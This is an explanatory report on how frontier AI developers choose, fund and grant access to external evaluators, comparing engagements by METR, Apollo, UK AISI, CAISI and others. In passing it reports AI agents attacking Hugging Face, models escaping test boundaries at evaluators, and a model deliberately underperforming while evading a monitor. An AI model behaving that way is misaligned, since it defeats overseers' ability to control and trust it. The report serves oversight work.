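Reviewing the method is most useful before testing begins, when the developer can still change the design. It also suits tests that few outsiders could repeat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a downloadable model that the company fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure for such training, so OpenAI asked external evaluators to review its work instead of repeating it. Over several weeks, it sent them records of test runs and details of the training. OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

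A reviewer of the whole argument looks for mistakes in reasoning. The Forum says developers sometimes treat a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is safe, or assume that attackers won't think of a simple technique. But a reviewer who only reads documents can't discover that a monitoring system described in them was switched off.

Robustness testing doesn't depend on the developer's choice of tests. If two teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, a shared mistake is less likely. If they disagree, someone has to find out whether the cause is the model version, the harness, the budget or a real error. The Forum also counts attempts to break through a model's safeguards as robustness testing.

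Outside experts who supplement a developer's evaluation can improve it a great deal without making it independent. Anthropic had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons test how much Claude Mythos Preview could help someone make such weapons. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests, and to score how much it would help a novice. Both developers used the experts' findings in their own assessments.

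The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that models near one may also need robustness testing. This saves effort, but the developer usually relies on its own tests to judge how far the model is from a threshold. If those tests miss a capability, the developer will choose the lighter external check. Occasional robustness tests of models that seem harmless would reduce this risk.

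### Writing a test and judging a conclusion

Irregular wrote CyScenarioBench, a set of cyber tests. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that the company uses these tests to measure whether a model can carry out a long chain of attacks, which might take an expert weeks or months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects developers' published scores. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable, so the benchmark is useful for ranking models.

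Suppose two developers use a test written by Irregular, an outside specialist, and both get a score of 37%. One concludes that its model is too dangerous to release widely, while the other concludes that its safeguards are adequate. Both can truthfully say that they used an external test, but Irregular has only helped them measure their models and hasn't endorsed either conclusion. To do that, it would have to see the other evidence, examine the safeguards and be free to disagree.

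Irregular would also be a poor choice to review the method in this case, because it would be judging its own test. A contractor that sells tests to a developer has a commercial reason not to criticise how the developer uses them. Irregular could still give an independent opinion in another engagement where it chooses the method and reports its own finding. A system card should therefore describe what an organisation did in each engagement, because readers can't infer its role from its name alone.

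### A procedure for choosing

The developer should start with a question that an evaluator could answer. "Is the model safe?" is too broad. Answering "Can this version, without its cyber safeguards, take over a small company's network?" requires robustness testing by someone with a suitable practice network. Answering "Do our results show that it can't?" requires a review of the argument, for which the evaluator may need the developer's documents but not the model. If the developer doesn't specify a question, the evaluator may run the tests it already has.

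The evaluator needs expertise in the relevant field, not just a good reputation in another. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered Anthropic's argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic would need to add specialists in those fields to settle the point.

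Elicitation is a separate skill from subject expertise. A virologist may recognise dangerous advice without knowing how to get it out of a model. A developer can check a candidate's elicitation skill by having them test an older model for which good results already exist. If the model scores far below those results in their tests, the candidate would probably underestimate the new model too. The Forum notes that people with both elicitation skill and deep knowledge of a field are scarce, so a developer may need to pair a specialist with an experienced evaluation team.

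Weak security can rule out an otherwise excellent evaluator. The Forum recommends that evaluators show they can protect sensitive access before they receive it. This is especially important for low-refusal models, and evaluators need to secure the test environment as well as their offices. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two external partners. An evaluator with weak security might still be suited to reviewing documents that contain nothing hazardous.

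Independence matters most when the evaluator has to judge the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator shows how hard this standard is to apply. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture's testers may do careful work, but their employer has a reason to protect its business partner's reputation.

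Finally, the evaluator needs enough people, time and computing power. METR began its official review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. A developer can help by involving the evaluator earlier or narrowing the question. If neither is possible, the developer should say which models the evaluator's opinion covers.

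### Who evaluates what

METR focuses on autonomy and AI research. Its time horizon measurements count as robustness tests because METR chooses the tasks and scoring. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, which is confirmation because the reviews examine Anthropic's own argument. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, which it defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Scheming can include sandbagging, so Apollo's work affects how far anyone can trust a low capability score. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes trying to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. This approach starts with the developer's claim, as confirmation does, but leaves the evaluator free to look for evidence against it.

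Apollo Research also wants evaluators to start before a model is finished. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. As with the developer's own tests, starting early matters most for threats that arise inside the company.

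In biology, SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI and others use, and Anthropic now names SecureBio as one of its evaluators. Developers often choose Irregular for cyber tests. Some evaluators cover several fields. Epoch AI, for example, is best known for tracking AI progress, but it also joined METR in testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

The number of evaluators is growing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and METR, as well as Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Their skills complement one another. For example, if Apollo suspected that a model was hiding an ability, Goodfire might be able to look for signs of it in the model's internal processing.

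#### Government evaluators

UK AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, and now runs simulated attacks on whole networks. Because it is part of the government, it can pass what it learns to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on how to protect themselves.

CAISI tests models for risks to national security. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from across the government may take part.

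A private evaluator would struggle to match a government evaluator on tests that involve classified information. A realistic test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon might itself contain secrets, so only people with security clearance could write it or mark the answers. The developer might not be able to see all the results and would then have to rely on the government's summary.

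The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI already had August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Together the agreements cover five of the leading American developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or the findings, so the public can't tell from it how often CAISI disagreed with a developer.

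CAISI also tests models from companies with which it has not announced such an agreement. According to NIST, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. Anyone can download that model's weights, so CAISI could test it without the developer's cooperation. An evaluator without an agreement can test a closed model only in the form available to the public, with its safeguards in place.

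### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what an external evaluator can add. Anthropic had already found that the model was very good at individual cyber tasks. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges ten times each, and the model solved them every time. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6.

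Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model did so reliably, but almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. These results showed that the model could find weaknesses and write exploits, but not whether it could use those skills over many hours to move through a network.

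UK AISI had a test for this, a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network, explores it and tries to take control of all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model was the first to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

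The average combines very different results. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. The model therefore improved mainly by sometimes getting past the obstacles that had stopped earlier models.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The test network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its test networks.

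The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. This provided little evidence of how well it can attack such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come first, which the score alone doesn't show.

Anthropic included very similar findings in the model's system card, attributing them to unnamed external partners. It reported that the model completed a corporate network attack estimated to take an expert over 10 hours, but not how many attempts the model needed. UK AISI's own report estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours, and gave the success rate and average number of steps, which let readers judge whether the success was a fluke.

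#### Which version the evaluator tested

In May, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Because the samples are small, the true success rate on The Last Ones could lie between 11% and 60% for the early checkpoint and between 31% and 83% for the newer one (Wilson's method). A difference this large could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, P = 0.37). The success on Cooling Tower and the results on other benchmarks make a real improvement more likely. If the observed rates are accurate and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times would have a 66% chance of at least one success with the early checkpoint and 94% with the newer one.

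According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version on 7 April to help them secure their software. The evaluation UK AISI published that month covered an earlier, internal version. Its results therefore probably understated what the model in use could do, even though UK AISI had tested carefully.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview checkpoint each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13), compared with about 3 months for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, but these estimates suggest a larger gap between the models than the results on The Last Ones did.

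An external evaluator should identify the exact version it tested, and the developer should say how that version differs from the one it releases. Saturated tests such as Cybench can't show that difference, so the evaluator may have to repeat at least the hardest part of its work on the final version.

### When an external evaluator disagrees

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report is the clearest public example of disagreement. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields, and that the risk of such automation causing a catastrophe was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the model's tools.

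Five employees did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which meant a probability below 50%. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then wrote that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

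The available answers were a more serious problem. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought the chance was 1%. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the result, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

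METR also criticised the argument itself, because showing that full automation of research is unlikely doesn't rule out the same dangers from partial automation. A model that could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results might speed up AI progress enough to create those dangers, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of its own evaluations and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence for a model already in wide use. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have that evidence, so the weakness in Anthropic's argument would matter more before a release.

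The review did affect what Anthropic planned to publish. METR expected the company to correct its description of the survey, and wrote one version of its review for the original report and another for the expected revision. The overall conclusion stayed the same. For other models, outside testing has supported the developer's findings. In June, for example, Anthropic said that METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 were consistent with its own finding on AI research.

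There appears to be no public case in which an external evaluator's finding reversed a developer's decision that a model was below a capability threshold. External evaluators may still have changed such decisions, because a developer that receives a worrying result before release can revise its assessment without publishing the earlier version. If developers recorded a dated provisional conclusion before receiving the external results, and published it with the final one, readers could see whether those results had changed the conclusion.

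## Agreeing on access, independence and publication

After a developer has picked an evaluator and a question, they must agree on what the evaluator will receive, who will pay and what the evaluator may publish. These terms determine how much an external test can show. An evaluator that had five days with a model that still refused harmful requests can describe what happened under those conditions, but it has little basis for saying the model lacks a dangerous capability.

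### How restrictions narrow a conclusion

Suppose a developer asks an outside team to test whether its new model could take over a small company's network, and the model fails. Each row of the table shows what the team could still conclude if the developer had restricted one term of their agreement.

| Term | Restriction | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early checkpoint | That checkpoint failed, and the released model may be better |
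| Low-refusal version | Only the version with normal safeguards | A user without a jailbreak would probably fail |
| Reasoning traces | Only answers and actions | The model failed, perhaps on purpose |
| Internal documents | No details of the developer's own tests | The model failed the team's tests, and the team can't judge the developer's argument |
| Computing budget | 10 million tokens per attempt | The model fails at that budget |
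| Time before release | One week | The model fails with the tools the team already had |

These limits matter much less when the model succeeds. A restricted test can therefore reveal a dangerous capability, but it can't provide much reassurance that the capability is absent, which is usually what the developer wants from the test.

Internal documents help an evaluator interpret its own results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. An evaluator who can read it can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it didn't know the answer or because it was following an instruction not to answer. A developer that won't share its own results can still confirm a specific statement about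 them. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The assurance had some value, but METR had to trust OpenAI's judgment of what counted as a contradiction.

Time is often the tightest restriction. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR hoped to fit thorough elicitation into a month, so a week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat a test after fixing a fault.

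A short visit can also force evaluators to use weaker methods. Three outside researchers investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the output of the agents they used for analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The misbehaviour the team confirmed is still real, but the investigation is weak evidence that there was no other misbehaviour.

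Security requirements can have a similar effect. Evaluators may have to use the developer's devices, work without their own software or keep the model off the internet. Each requirement is reasonable for a model with reduced safeguards, especially after the escapes of 2026. But if evaluators can't run their best harness on the developer's machines, they should report that their result comes from a weaker harness.

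### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have no common vocabulary for access, so "the evaluator had early access" can describe very different arrangements. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

An evaluator can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access adds the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text) and gradients (how its output would change if those numbers or its weights changed slightly).

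| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access to several checkpoints and low-refusal versions, with reasoning traces and the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
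| Information | Main topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, general statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets, design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No additional time | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

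Level 1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests, including low-refusal versions of the model and its reasoning traces. With these, an evaluator can rule out refusals as the cause of a low score and has some chance of noticing sandbagging. Many evaluators have had less access than this.

The most valuable addition at Level 2 is fine-tuning, which was the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities in the experiments on password-locked models. Log-probabilities reduce the margin of error on multiple-choice tests. If the evaluator can read the probability that the model gives to the correct option, the model's inconsistency between runs no longer adds noise. In the earlier example of a 100-question test on which a model scores 60%, the margin of error was 9.6 points with one run per question and 8.0 points with ten. If those questions were multiple-choice, log-probabilities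 would reduce it to 1.96 × √(0.16/100) = 7.8 points after a single run. The benefit is smaller for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produced in that run.

With Level 3 access, evaluators can look for signs of deception in the model's activations, or alter its internal state to bring out behaviour that prompts don't. The evidence that these methods work comes from models with downloadable weights. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried them on a closed frontier model.

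The risks also grow with each level. At Level 1, a dishonest evaluator could use a low-refusal model to plan a real cyberattack. At Level 2, someone could work out details of the model's size and architecture from log-probabilities, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset might help an attacker. Activations and gradients could let someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly achievable for frontier developers. OpenAI, for example, has previously offered fine-tuning on custom data and access to log-probabilities. However, they based the levels on public information and acknowledge that private arrangements may differ. When they wrote, in January 2026, no company appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. Two of the arrangements OpenAI announced in November 2026 are longer, but neither is a pre-release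 capability evaluation.

### Deep access or the minimum necessary

The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous capability that nobody detects. Deeper access can also reduce false positives, because an evaluator with time to rerun a surprising success may discover that the model found a shortcut. Outsiders also have more reason to trust a developer's claim if the evaluator could check it properly.

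The opposing principle, familiar from computer security, is to give people only the information their task requires. The Frontier Model Forum points out that replicating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. The exact procedure may also reveal dangerous techniques, or depend on trade secrets and infrastructure that a company can't share securely. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising outside evaluators also takes up the time of staff who have to prepare the release.

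Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can study a model through an interface that doesn't expose its weights, or work on the company's premises. Developers can issue temporary accounts that close automatically, log which files evaluators open, and have one employee handle all the evaluator's requests. Some more ambitious tools, such as secure enclaves (protected hardware that lets each side keep its data from the other), are still too slow and awkward for routine use on large models.

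Giving evaluators only what they need works well when the question is narrow. To replicate one biology test, they need the prompts, the marking criteria and the right model version, but not the architecture. This approach works badly when they are looking for something unexpected, because nobody can list in advance what they will need. The developer also usually decides what is necessary, and it has an interest in that decision.

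Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a new arrangement that offers a partial solution. The nonprofit's staff can request more access as they work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, so it can still protect its secrets, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

Evaluators also need to keep their private tests confidential, since a developer that sees one could train on it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. The staff expect this confidentiality to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators.

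### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Transluce has a similar arrangement for its pilot with OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

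According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI offered its assessors either funding or subsidised computing in 2025, and said that payment never depended on whether the results were favourable. This policy removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still have a reason to do so.

Refusing money doesn't solve this completely, because access is also valuable. METR could not do much of its work if the large developers stopped cooperating. Donations also may not pay for as many evaluators as the industry now wants. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made this point in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), arguing that evaluators need "a viable business model". A fund that all developers paid into, with someone else choosing the evaluators, would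 make each evaluator less dependent on the company it evaluates, but none of the arrangements described here works that way.

It helps readers to know who paid for an evaluation, what the payment covered, and whether the evaluator has other business with the developer. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation and the checks on the result. Its list would be more useful if it also included payment and the developer's control over the report's text.

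### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Suppose external evaluators complete ten assessments, four of which are unfavourable, and developers block two of those four. The public then sees eight reports, of which 25% are unfavourable, instead of ten, of which 40% are. The published reports may all be accurate, but together they give too optimistic a picture. The right to publish negative results therefore matters even if a developer rarely interferes.

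Developers often have some discretion over which external findings they publish. When the Future of Life Institute asked who had tested o3 before its release, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). OpenAI said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so a reader of the card can't know which findings it considered irrelevant.

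The strongest form of control is a veto over the whole report. A more limited form lets a developer approve or reject individual pieces of confidential evidence. METR used this limited form for a study of risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It gave each company a private report and let the companies decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control over the public version.

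Removing evidence can still weaken a report. If METR concludes that a company's monitoring is inadequate but can't describe the incident that shows this, readers have to trust its judgment. An evaluator should at least be able to say that something is missing and whether the omission changes the argument. Apollo Research negotiated such rights with OpenAI and calls them "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

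Developers may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears. Such a delay is sensible for security flaws. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent, found flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session. Publishing those immediately would have put users at risk. There is less reason to delay a finding that the developer's tests are poorly designed, since it doesn't expose users to attack. In either case, the agreement should set a deadline after which the evaluator may publish, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem.

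Publication rights have mattered in practice. After taking Anthropic's corrections into account, METR was still able to write in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out some of these terms in more detail than most company policies. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, as well as running their own tests.

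Under the Code, a developer doesn't need an external evaluation for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

Both exceptions could apply often. The first depends on a comparison between models, like the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 5.5, and carries the same risk of inheriting a mistake. On the second, the Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, so a developer that relies on that exception should say whom it approached and when.

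The Code's provisions on access use the word "appropriate", which can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these standards, but this is their own interpretation. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Evaluators had only one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where appropriate, evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. For monitoring after release, external evaluators should have access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, including the models' reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues infer that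 the same versions should be available before release, since the security risks are much the same. Their argument is reasonable, but the Code doesn't state this as a rule.

The Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and externally valid if the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Too little time can undermine both. An evaluator with a week may be unable to find out why a task failed, and may have to use a simple practice network instead of a realistic one.

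### Audits and the White House accord

A compliance audit examines whether a company did what a law or its own framework required, while a capability evaluation examines what a model can do. Suppose a framework requires a cyber test with 10 million tokens per attempt. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result and sent it to the right committee. The company would pass, even if an evaluator using 100 million tokens could show that the model is far more capable than the test suggested.

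Conversely, a company might skip a test it had promised to run on a model that turns out to be harmless. It would fail the audit, even though no capability evaluation would reveal a problem.

An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them from 1 January 2028. MINT Research reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched after leading policy research at OpenAI, supported it. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for such audits and argues that a credible audit requires deep access to non-public information. Without that access, an auditor may only be able to compare the company's documents with each other.

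An auditor's qualifications also matter. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. The register could help companies find auditors and make misconduct easier to report, but it wouldn't determine what auditors have to test.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This wording lets each company choose the kind of examination, and a company could keep the promise without letting anyone outside test a model.

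### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems, so they can examine how a model was made as well as the finished model. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to bringing them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent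 chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it may share such details when the stakes justify it. For the same reason, the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

The restriction on architecture could matter. If Anthropic changed a model so that it did more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, evaluators would need to know this to judge how much they could learn from its transcripts.

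Anthropic has three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier.

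OpenAI followed with its own version on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, in training and in use inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

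The table compares some engagements from 2025 and 2026. A dash marks a detail that may be recorded elsewhere, such as in a system card.

| Engagement | Time | Material | Reasoning traces | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and UK AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week | Model before release | — | — |
| METR's study of four developers | February and March 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Yes | Approves non-public evidence |
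| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour | Yes | — |
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Internal systems, without model architecture | — | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | One chapter of a risk report | — | Must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints and training data | — | Can request redactions of confidential information |
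| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal one | Yes | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal models |

Transluce will therefore be able to study an unreleased model but not tell the public what it finds. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders would learn about a problem only if it also appeared in a released model.

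Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

#### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Employees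 often know which tests their colleagues distrust, but they may not say if the company is watching.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company has legitimate reasons to limit contact, since its researchers know valuable secrets, but those reasons already existed when Altman made his promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much of what the assessors examine.

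CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with external evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors. The private staff interviews that METR proposed that month would help, provided employees also knew in advance what they were allowed to say.

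Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

#### What embedded evaluators add to capability findings

OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none will directly show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Mowshowitz also notes that none examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

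Apollo's work could still affect how far readers trust OpenAI's capability findings. Apollo will test several claims, including that people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts at subversion. OpenAI's monitor missed most of the answers that Astra deliberately got wrong when instructed to underperform. If Apollo finds that such reasoning is hard to detect in general, every finding that a model lacks a capability will need stronger support, for instance from fine-tuning.

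No embedded team appears to have published a full assessment by early December 2026. METR had been inside Anthropic for less than two months, and Transluce was due to start at OpenAI that month. Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027, counted from the announcement. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how evaluation results inform decisions to release a model.

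## Using shared guidance to justify an evaluation method

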